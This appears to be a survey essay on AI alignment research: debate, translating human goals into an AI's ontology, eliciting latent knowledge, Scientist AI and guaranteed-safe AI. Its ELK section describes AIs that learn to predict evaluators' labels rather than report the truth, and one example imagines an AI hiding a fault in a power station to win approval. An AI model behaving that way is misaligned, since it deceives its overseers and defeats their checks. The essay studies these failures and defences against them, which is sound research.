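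Researchers could instead study questions that have no answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did this with subjective questions, measuring the models' beliefs beforehand, and its title states the main result. This is mildly encouraging, because a judge who favours sincere debaters gives them a reason to be sincere. But a sincere debater can be wrong, and if both debaters learned the same mistake, neither will point it out.

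It is better to test debate on questions that nobody can answer yet but that will be answered soon, such as how an experiment that is still running will turn out. The debaters can't have memorised the answer, the researchers can't give it away by accident, and the debate can be scored once the result is known. We would still have to generalise from questions that get answered to questions that never do. How risky that is depends on why debate worked in the cases we could check.

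An incorrect computer program usually fails on some particular input. A critic can name that input, and a judge can work through it without being able to write the program. When a false answer has a weak point like this, it seems reasonable to expect debate to help even if nobody knows the answer in advance. In ethics, an opponent can sometimes show that a principle would permit killing a stranger in the street, and the judge can see the problem without a complete theory of ethics.

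Forecasts about the distant future mostly lack such weak points. A critic can catch a forecaster who contradicts herself or gets the physics wrong, but many incompatible forecasts would survive this criticism. A judge choosing between them would have little to go on except which debater sounded more convincing.

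## Translating human goals into an AI's ontology

People can agree with an AI about every fact and still not get what they want from it, if it describes the facts in different concepts. Suppose Ernie asks a machine to maximise the number of objects in his bag, and the machine counts objects as Maxi does. It can give him four coins for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of two coins and five. Ernie would take the four, because the gamble gives him only 3.5 objects on average. But the machine counts 15 objects for four coins, 3 for two and 31 for five, so it expects 17 objects on average from the gamble and takes it. Neither is wrong about the bag, but to do what Ernie wants, the machine has to convert its counts into his before it averages them.

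### When an agent replaces its own model

An AI can face the same problem when it improves its own model of the world, as de Blanc showed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Programmers often state an agent's goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's model. Suppose the goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and the model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the new model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

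Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs could avoid the crisis, because those inputs stay the same whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and the agent might tamper with its inputs instead of making those changes.

He suggests translating the goal. Let U be the utility function on the old model. If φ is a map from new states to old ones, the agent can give each new state s the utility U(φ(s)). When φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent averages their utilities. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible:

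1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with ψ, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and check that the two models also predict the same sensory inputs.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map that a computer search found in ten attempts, with rounded numbers. The last column adds an invented goal under which the four old cells are worth 0, 2, 4 and 10.

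| New cell | Old cell | Utility, original goal | Utility, invented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, which seems correct. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

The method also has a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve, because it compares only predictions. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep an original painting on the wall, and its model includes one state with the original there and another with a perfect forgery. The two states look the same and respond to the robot's actions in the same way, so a map that swaps them scores exactly as well as the right one, and the robot might end up guarding the forgery. Putnam's permutation argument uses the same kind of swap on a larger scale, but here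 the swap changes what the robot does.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's programmers knew what the first model's states stood for because they wrote it themselves, but nobody wrote the model in a person's head. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables in that model. We see light and hear sounds, but we care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which we infer. We also care about their actual state, not our estimate of it. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out.

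Suppose an AI tries to learn our values by showing us pictures of possible worlds and asking us to rank them. We rank a world low when its newspapers show mass graves, but we miss a massacre that no newspaper reported. The AI may conclude that we prefer massacres to stay out of the news. We could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but we can't foresee all their effects, and some of them may not fit our concepts at all, just as proposals for genetic engineering would not have fit a medieval farmer's.

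An AI that plans with the human model inherits our errors, but the things we value may not appear in the AI's own, better model. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

Learning English probably solves part of the problem by teaching an AI what we mean by words like "happy", and today's language models interpret ordinary requests well. But an AI could understand a request perfectly and still pursue a different goal. If its training rewarded it whenever a person pressed a button, it might know exactly what she wanted from a power station and still design one with a hidden fault that she would notice only after pressing the button. Ordinary usage may also fail to settle how a word applies to new cases, which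 are where a powerful AI's choices matter most.

Some statisticians would question whether latent variables have an "actual state". *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's warning that they "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". On his view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for the fact that people who do well on one verbal test tend to do well on others. Some psychologists answer that latent variable models make sense only if the variables are real.

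*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) uses depression to show why translating goals matters. We talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes several symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Even if they are right, adding a variable for depression to a model can be worthwhile because it makes the model shorter or faster. A person who adopts the variable for convenience may come to care about it. An AI that models the symptoms in detail but has no variable for depression must then work out how to help her get rid of her depression.

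### Ihrig's definition of alignment

Ihrig proposes a definition of alignment that takes this gap into account. He starts from Paul Christiano's definition, on which an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what the person wants. Ihrig objects that what the person wants and what the AI is trying to do belong to different ontologies, so they can't be exactly the same thing. On his definition, an AI is *partially aligned* with a person when:

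- The person has a concept P_H and values it.
- The AI has a concept P_A and is optimising for it.
- There is a universal concept U that is a faithful translation of P_H and corresponds robustly with P_A.

The AI is *fully aligned* when this holds for every concept the person values and the AI prioritizes those concepts as the person does.

Two concepts correspond when they tend to apply in the same situations. The correspondence is *robust* if this remains true when someone optimises for one of them. Suppose a market has 990 real apples and 10 wax ones, and the AI's concept of an apple covers both. In this market, 99% of the things the concept covers are real apples. But if we ask the AI to get as many apples as possible for our money, and wax ones are cheaper to make, it may order only wax ones.

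The definition captures an important requirement, that an AI's concepts remain accurate while it acts on them. But Ihrig acknowledges that he leaves "faithful translation" undefined, and defining it is most of the difficulty. The obvious candidate for U is a trivial translation that is clearly wrong. It applies in exactly those states of the universe in which the person would *think* there was an apple, so it matches her concept perfectly but includes every wax apple that would fool her. An AI that optimised for it would only need to make her believe she had apples.

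A faithful translation must therefore depart from her judgements in some cases, and the definition doesn't tell us which. If she calls a wax apple an apple, we think she has made a mistake. If she calls a laboratory-grown fruit an apple, it is much less clear whether she is mistaken or is showing us what she means by the word. Lewis would tell us to prefer the more natural concept, which excludes "apples and wax copies of apples" but may not settle whether she means a botanical species or a kind of food.

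### Whether the universal concept is needed

In Ihrig's framework, any set of possible states of the universe is a universal concept, so some universal concept matches the AI's concept exactly. Since this match is guaranteed, the important question is whether the AI's concept stays close to a faithful translation of the person's concept. We might hope to check this by comparing the two minds directly.

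But directly comparing the two minds' concepts can't detect errors that both minds share. If neither the person nor the AI can tell wax apples from real ones, their concepts match, but the person still gets a wax apple when they wanted one to eat. To call this a failure, we have to refer to something outside both minds.

We don't need a complete description of the universe, or a uniquely correct ontology, to say that she can't digest wax. Ernie and Maxi would agree that she got the wrong thing, however many objects they thought she got. The universal concept lets the definition allow for errors that everybody makes, but facts about the apples could do that too.

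Demski doubts that translation should be the aim. There may be no good translation between two ontologies, and then we would want the AI to recognise this instead of acting on the least bad one. He proposes that, *according to the person's own beliefs*, the AI's estimate of what the person cares about should track its true value. Suppose you can't quite understand a psychiatrist's new theory of depression, but you know that she is well trained and that the theory has led to better treatments. You might trust her diagnosis more than your own, even though her concepts differ from yours. The AI's estimates should correlate with the true value and not with your estimate, since the AI could make your estimate match its own by fooling you.

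Demski's proposal is better than the trivial translation because it allows that the person could be wrong about whether she is depressed. But she could also be wrong about whether the AI tracks her depression. His condition concerns when it makes sense for her to rely on the AI, whereas Ihrig's definition concerns whether the AI is in fact aligned, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

### Natural latents

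In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the strongest attempt to guarantee a translation without a third ontology. Two models can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures, a problem W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem and ask which latent variables in one model must still have a translation in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in these two parts. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

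- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning about X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

In a container of gas at equilibrium, the temperature approximately meets both conditions for two regions that are far enough apart. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help us predict the details of the other.

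The theorem is that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. The exact case has a short proof:

1. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals f₁(X₁) and also f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix a value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they don't vary.
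4. So each value of Bob's variable fixes the value of Alice's.

Natural variables are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob might use all of X₁ as his latent variable, since once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob might equally use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

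Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol tosses it in two runs of 1,000. Given the bias, the two runs are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. We can tell whether most tosses in the first run were heads by looking at that run, and we can nearly always guess it from the second, because the two runs have different majorities less than 2% of the time. After seeing the second run, we have on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first run's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

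The majority is not a natural latent, because two coins that both land mostly heads can have very different biases, so knowing the majority doesn't make the runs independent. The bias is approximately natural. If it is 0.7, the two runs typically give estimates that differ by about two percentage points. Bob may describe the coin by its odds, or by how far its centre of gravity is from the middle. As long as his description explains why the two runs resemble each other, we can use it to work out roughly what Alice means by the bias.

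### What the translation theorem leaves open

If we want our own goals to survive translation, we are in Alice's position, so *our* concepts have to be natural, and many of them may not be. Suppose half of a population sleeps badly, half has a low mood, and 90% of people have both symptoms or neither. Since all four combinations occur, neither symptom determines the other, and no informative variable can be worked out exactly from each symptom separately. So there is no exact natural latent, though "depression" might well explain why the symptoms usually match. If depression has dozens of symptoms, we can do better by dividing them into two large groups, each of which may be enough for a diagnosis. Wentworth and Lorell recommend a similar grouping for rolls of a die.

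The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but only about X₁ and X₂. A person and an AI could agree about the temperature in two halves of a room and disagree about everything else. The theorem could therefore still apply to an AI that predicts other things better than people do, which is largely why people would want its help. But the person and the AI must also agree on how to divide that part of the world into X₁ and X₂, so the proof assumes some shared way of describing things.

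Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't show how to find it or which natural latent a word refers to. It also doesn't protect against errors that Alice and Bob share. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone studying this work, criticizes it for having too few worked examples and being too vague about how the mathematics applies to them.

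These are serious gaps, but the theorem still gives a reason to expect some concepts to survive a change of ontology. It requires no privileged vocabulary beyond the agreed division. Everitt should not object to an exact natural latent either, because we can determine its value from the observed variables.

### Whether a network has an ontology to translate

Translating human goals into an AI's ontology assumes that the AI has something we can call its concepts. In one simple picture, a network converts its input x into concepts and then reasons with them, so its output is R(O(x)), where O is the ontology and R is the reasoner. Some people in the field doubt this picture, which comes from how thinking feels to us and may not be accurate even for humans. A network might filter its input a little more at each layer, with no point at which reasoning begins. Or there might be many places to divide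 the network into O and R, each giving a different ontology. If the division could be made at any layer, calling one of them "the ontology" tells us very little.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two senses of "ontology" and concludes that, strictly speaking, a language model does not use an ontology in either sense. It still finds ontological commitments in ChatGPT's answers, such as a division between living organisms and inanimate objects. *Asking without Telling* (2020) reports that two early language networks, BERT and ELMo, contained stable and consistent categories. Its method gave a classifier a yes-or-no task and made it sort the examples into subclasses that nobody had specified. Some subclasses matched familiar categories such as persons, and others separated large numbers from small ones.

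An agent could also have several ontologies, as people do. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo expects how alien an AI's concepts are to depend on the subject. If an AI has learned to pick out dogs by the features people use, a more advanced one may have no better way to do it. In physics, people have often replaced their own theoretical concepts, and an advanced AI would probably replace more of them. This is speculative, but it would be moderately good news for translating human goals, since many of the things people care about are more like dogs than quantum fields.

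The doubts are a stronger objection to finding a neat list of an AI's concepts than to translation. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Bob's latent variable could be the entire internal state of a network, if that state meets the mediation condition. A human concept could then be a function of that state even if no part of the network resembled the concept, though the function might be far too complicated for anyone to find.

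### Learning values from mistaken feedback

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a person's ontology as a set of features. They assume that you can calculate the value of what an AI does by multiplying each feature's strength by how much the person likes that feature, then adding the results. The person can't always see the true strengths, so her feedback depends on the strengths she believes are there.

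In one example, an evaluator scores computer programs. Suppose she gives 3 to a program she believes is valid, and −2 to one she believes is equally valid but has a security flaw. We can infer that she values the flaw at −5. Now suppose the first program also has a security flaw, which she missed. By her own values it deserves −2, so we can correct her score without replacing her values with anyone else's.

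This is a concrete way to avoid the trivial translation, but it works only if we know her features, what she believes about each program, and which features the programs really have. If she had never noticed a flaw in any program, her feedback would be compatible with liking flaws. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes she sees are varied enough. They also point out that we could always describe a person with a single feature called "goodness", which would fit any feedback but be useless, because measuring it would require already knowing that person's values.

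Nobody has a list of the features people use, so the paper relaxes this requirement. It requires only a richer set of features, from which a linear map that also fits the person's beliefs can recover the features she uses. The paper suggests that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a set, because interpretability researchers have had some success using linear maps to find human concepts in them. The paper is theoretical and proposes this idea for future experiments.

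### What would make a translation correct

Suppose someone asks an AI to cure her depression, but the AI has no single variable for depression. It finds a treatment that lifts people's mood but leaves them as sleepless and exhausted as before. Has the AI done what she asked?

For a realist, a translation is correct if it refers to the same thing in the world as the person's concept does. Suppose a patient asks an AI to cure their depression. If one underlying condition causes the symptoms, a treatment is a cure only if it removes that condition, whatever the patient and the AI believe. If there is no such condition, a realist has to say either that "depression" refers to the group of symptoms or that it refers to nothing, in which case there is nothing to translate.

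A pluralist can accept both the description with one hidden condition and the one with linked symptoms if they fit the facts equally well. Hirsch's test for matching sentences would count a translation as correct if the person's sentence and the AI's are true in the same possible situations. The test has to cover situations that only the AI could bring about, because translations that agree about every patient so far may disagree about the current one. Translating a goal also takes more than matching when sentences are true. The machine's counts matched Ernie's in every situation, but it still chose the wrong gamble until it converted the counts.

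Pragmatists would judge a translation by whether people would go on accepting it as they learned more and lived with the results. They can apply this test even where a realist finds nothing to translate. Demski imagines a society that justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives on the grounds that they make the ghosts of ancestors happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, people might keep all of these values, drop them all, or keep only those they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, and would want help thinking it through. A realist can offer the same help, but has to treat it as advice about what to value next rather than as a translation of the old goal.

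An AI could meet the pragmatist's standard by changing what people accept. It might persuade the patient that sleeplessness was never part of the problem. To prevent this, a pragmatist would have to exclude acceptance gained in ways the patient would object to if she understood them, and checking this would again require finding out what the AI had really done.

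## AI systems asked to report the truth or to plan with a verified world model

Even if an AI has a concept that matches a person's, it may not use that concept when it answers her questions. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a way to train an AI to report what it knows, including things that people can't check.

In the standard example, an AI runs the doors and alarms of a vault, and the owners watch the diamond inside through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The owners' screen looks the same as before, but the AI may know what happened, because it has to predict events in the vault to guard it. The owners would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

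They could train it by showing it recordings, asking whether the diamond is there, and rewarding answers that match their own labels. But for every recording they label correctly, "is the diamond there?" has the same answer as "would people who watched this think it is there?". An AI that learned to answer the second question would be tracking people's opinions about the diamond instead of the diamond. It would get full marks in training, and would say the diamond was there when the photograph went up.

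A capable AI probably represents what is true separately from what people believe. To predict that Sally will look for her marble in the basket and be surprised, a model needs to represent where the marble is as well as where she thinks it is. The difficulty is getting the AI to answer from its representation of what is true.

### True answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses *causal influence diagrams* to state the problem. These diagrams show the AI's decisions, its reward and the variables in its environment, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI observes the variable before it decides.

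In the paper's main example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it, so it is latent for both. The developers can reward only what they can observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram, M\*, for the true structure of the environment and another, Mᴬ, for the AI's own beliefs about it. They then define two standards for an answer to a question about a variable Y:

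- The answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y in M\*.
- The answer is *honest* if no other value of Y is more probable according to Mᴬ, given what the AI has observed.

To count as a truthful agent, an AI must give true answers however its environment changes, for example if it is moved to a hotter country or a wind gauge jams. This is a very demanding kind of tracking, whereas honesty only requires the AI to give its best guess.

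People can honestly say what they believe and still be wrong, either because they lack information or because they have a bad model of their situation. A football referee lacks information when he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. He has a bad model when his linesmen are perfect but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call.

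If neither problem arises, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Friedl and colleagues prove this in three steps:

1. Assume that the AI's observations settle the question. Given those observations, M\* then assigns a probability of 1 to the true answer.
2. Apply Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents. If the AI's reward falls short of the best possible by at most δ under every change, the probabilities in Mᴬ differ from those in M\* by at most a constant times δ.
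3. Once that error is below one half, the true answer is also the most probable one in Mᴬ, so it is the AI's honest answer.

The first step is a strong assumption. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed don't usually determine whether the sun was shining, so even a perfectly honest AI would sometimes be wrong about it.

### Why perfect labels are not enough

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect, and an AI that can spot every bug earns a point whenever its answer matches her label. The AI could say what it believes about each program, or it could give the label it expects from her. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that does the second an *evaluation simulator*. The numbers in the table are invented.

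| What the AI does | Points for 1,000 programs, all labels right | Points for 1,000 programs, engineer misses 20 timing bugs | True answers on 1,000 new programs, 20 with timing bugs she would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it believes | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Predicts the label | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |

When the engineer regularly misses timing bugs in training, the simulator earns more reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer mislabelled 2% of programs at random, the AI would still earn the most reward by reporting what it believed.

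Their main theorem covers the case in which every training label is right, but the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. An AI that reports the truth and one that simulates the evaluator then give the same answers throughout training. If the training method doesn't favor one AI over another when both perform equally well there, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

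This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that such training can't guarantee honesty. Ten green emeralds don't rule out "all emeralds are grue" either, yet we have reasons to expect the next one to be green. Similarly, training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, since neural networks tend towards simple ones. Honest answers may be simpler to produce because they don't require a model of the engineer, but an AI that learned from human writing already has a good model of people, so this is far from certain. The theorem shows that developers need something besides training scores, such as a way to inspect the AI's internal workings.

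The results also depend on several other assumptions:

- The true model and the AI's model contain the same variables, and each question picks out one of them in a language the developers and the AI share.
- The AI is never mistaken about what it observes, and makes the best possible use of its model.
- Questions ask for the value of a variable, not about what causes what, and the AI answers with its best guess instead of probabilities.
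- The evaluator reasons from the true model, even when some facts are hidden from it.
- For the theorem about when honesty and truthfulness coincide, and the one about learnable mistakes, the environment has one decision and one reward. The best policy must vary with the circumstances, and the AI's answers must affect nothing except its reward. Even then, the theorems hold for "almost all" such environments.

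The assumption that answers affect only the reward is unrealistic for an AI whose advice people follow, but the main theorem doesn't depend on it. Most of the other assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so dropping them wouldn't make training on labels safer.

The assumption about shared variables sets aside what Christiano and colleagues called *ontology mismatch*. This makes the result more relevant to the question of access, because even if people and an AI shared a single correct ontology, training on labels could produce an AI that predicts people's opinions.

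Honesty is hard to define when an AI and the person questioning it don't share variables. An AI with no variable for depression can't report that variable's most probable value, unless something like a natural latent guarantees a translation. Truthfulness can still make sense in this case, because the question "is she depressed?" might have a true answer.

### Judging statements instead of beliefs

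Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness partly because it avoids the question of what an AI believes. They also worried that a standard of honesty could backfire. A sales system that earned more by praising a product, but could say only what it believed, would have an incentive to become deluded about the product.

No system can avoid every falsehood, so they suggested banning *negligent* falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Nobody would have to prove that the AI intended to deceive or that anyone suffered harm, and the standard could rise as AI improved.

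Evans and colleagues imagine adjudication bodies and certification bodies applying a truthfulness standard. The first would rule on disputed statements, and the second would test whether whole systems are reliably truthful. Companies could set these bodies up themselves, or the law could require them. Evans and colleagues warn that any such body will make errors, and that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. They therefore want the rules to target egregious falsehoods, leave AI systems free to propose unconventional theories, and give little weight to precedent.

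An adjudicator is also an evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' sense. If its mistakes are predictable, a company that trains its AI to pass will train it to predict the adjudicator. Comparing a system with others of its time has the same weakness as using a jury of similar models, because if all the systems have learned the same mistake, none of them counts as negligent. The proposal is better suited to catching claims we can already recognise as false than to finding out what happened to the diamond.

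Evans and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow. People judging a very capable AI's statements may be like hunter-gatherers judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, so the judges may need help from other AIs, for example through debate.

The standard doesn't require a single correct ontology. An adjudicator who understood what Ernie and Maxi each meant by "object" could accept both of their counts.

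### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue the idea, wants to build an AI that understands the world without wanting anything from it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the latest version of this *Scientist AI*. It works in three stages:

1. Software sorts the training data into facts and reports. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a report that someone said something. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that it made the claim.
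2. A *Predictor* learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given the data. When it explains why someone wrote X, it must consider "X is true" as one of the possible causes.
3. A *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

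Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Without such rewards, it should have no reason to develop goals or manipulate people.

Bengio and colleagues call a causal model *correct* if the probabilities it implies are the true ones for everything their variables describe. More than one model can be correct in this sense. For example, mass in kilograms could determine mass in pounds in one model and the reverse could hold in another, and their method couldn't distinguish the two. They also expect theories from physics and chemistry to coexist within one model. The design therefore doesn't need one true ontology.

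It does need at least one correct model among the possibilities it considers. Bayesians needed something similar for their predictions to merge with the real chances. Bengio and colleagues reply that their models can be computer programs of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific theory. But the success of known theories doesn't show that this very wide range of possibilities includes the truth.

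The Predictor itself has a more modest target, the Bayesian *posterior*, which is the set of probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data. "Honest" here means faithful to the posterior, so an honest Predictor will miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. They also do not promise convergence on moral truth, if there is any.

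#### Whether "true" means true

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. (Ward is an author of both papers.) The worry is that the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "a careful person would conclude that X". If careful people were right about every fact in the training data, both readings would fit those facts equally well.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a statement's meaning depends on more than the examples people have verified. "The diamond is gone" has to fit with paraphrases, translations, police reports and camera faults, and the ordinary meaning should explain all of these more briefly than a deviant one. The impossibility theorem allows this kind of extra consideration. The answer also resembles Lewis's reply to Putnam, but it relies on short explanations instead of natural classes. As with "grue", though, which explanation is shortest can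 depend on the language we write it in.

They call this a premise that needs testing. One could check whether the Predictor gives the same answer to a question in French and English, or whether it separates "X is true" from "experts say X". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be keeping the meanings of these hidden variables from drifting. He suggested comparing those meanings with how ordinary language models use the same words. Such tests can reveal inconsistency, but they would miss a consistent misunderstanding that both systems share.

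Bengio concedes that the Predictor may answer "unknown" even when it knows the answer. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, we can still trust the Predictor's confident answers, and that a guardrail needs nothing more because it can block any action whose safety is in doubt. This seems right if the Predictor's words keep their meaning, but if they don't, a confident answer could be a true answer to a different question from the one we asked.

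#### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

The paper's main safety theorem bounds the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. Suppose we group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.

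The proof takes only a few lines. The argument depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 people only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

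Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small only because it does assume independence. A Predictor that had not learned how slow manipulation works might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors had that blind spot, the chance would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues can reply that training includes many questions about harm, so it would penalise a broad blind spot, and further training should remove it. This works only if the posterior itself accounts for the manipulation.

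Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail lets through 1,000 answers, each of which raises the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01. If these effects add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The paper therefore requires a separate limit for the whole period of use, but leaves the method for enforcing it to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with partly independent controls. These controls would help most if they didn't learn about harm from the same data as the Predictor.

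### Guaranteed safe AI

A mathematical proof might give more assurance than a Predictor's estimate. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests developing an "Engineer AI" that would have to prove its devices safe enough, and methods other than AI would check the proofs. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed a broader approach called "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out a programme for ARIA, a British government research agency, with the aim of "constructing guaranteed safety".

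The approach combines a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate showing that the system meets the specification. Finding a certificate can be very hard, so an AI does it. Checking one is much easier, so a small program that people have good reason to trust can do it, and nobody has to trust the AI.

Suppose a water tank overflows at 100 litres. A controller switches on a pump when the tank holds 80 litres, and the pump takes two minutes to start. In the model, between 0 and 5 litres flow in each minute, and the pump removes 6 litres a minute once it is running. The tank can then hold at most 80 + 2 × 5 = 90 litres before the level starts to fall, so it never overflows.

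The model is a poor predictor, because we can't use it to predict whether the next minute will bring 1 litre or 4. The guarantee still holds as long as the real inflow stays within the model's range. For this purpose, a model is correct if it covers every possibility that matters. But if a pipe bursts and 12 litres a minute pour in, the tank reaches 104 litres before the pump starts. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this case because it assumes that the inflow stays within the range.

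#### What has happened to the programme

Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the original plan had both a technical aim and a political one, which was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". She now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. AI has also improved faster than the programme expected, so ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning work and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

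The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe a program far more completely than they can describe a town or an economy. In an earlier American project, verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood expert attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The programme has narrowed its immediate aims, but this does not show that the original idea was impossible.

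#### Which ontology a guarantee needs

Ammann's programme aims for what she calls a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which engineers can combine many modelling languages, such as differential equations for a motor and discrete steps for the software that controls it. A pluralist could readily use this framework, since the programme doesn't look for the one true ontology. The framework also allows for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, which suits a model that only has to cover the possibilities.

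Accounting for every serious way things could go wrong can be harder than predicting well. A forecaster who ignores burst pipes will be right on most days, but a safety proof that ignores them may fail when a pipe bursts. The engineers need variables that register all of these failures, but they don't need a uniquely correct list of what exists.

No proof can establish that the world model is accurate. Ammann expects people to focus on auditing the specification and the assumptions, with AI helping to find counterexamples. She also wants monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs, and backup controllers that can take over. If the model of a water tank assumed a slower inflow, a flow meter reading 12 litres a minute would show that the model was wrong. The reading would help only if someone had thought to install a meter and the backup controller could act before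 the water reached the top.

Tanks and operating systems are also much easier to model than people. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that neural networks are difficult to prove safe, partly because they often model chaotic processes such as human behaviour. Checkable certificates may solve part of this problem, by proving something about a network that controls a power grid, but we still wouldn't know how to write down every way a persuasive AI could change someone's mind.

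Ammann similarly concedes that in climate science, epidemiology and economics, evidence is so varied and causes so uncertain that it may be necessary to check models for consistency instead of correctness. This would still be useful, since it could reveal contradictions in a climate model. But a consistent model can be false, like the past that Russell's novelist invented, so scientists would still have to compare its forecasts with the weather.
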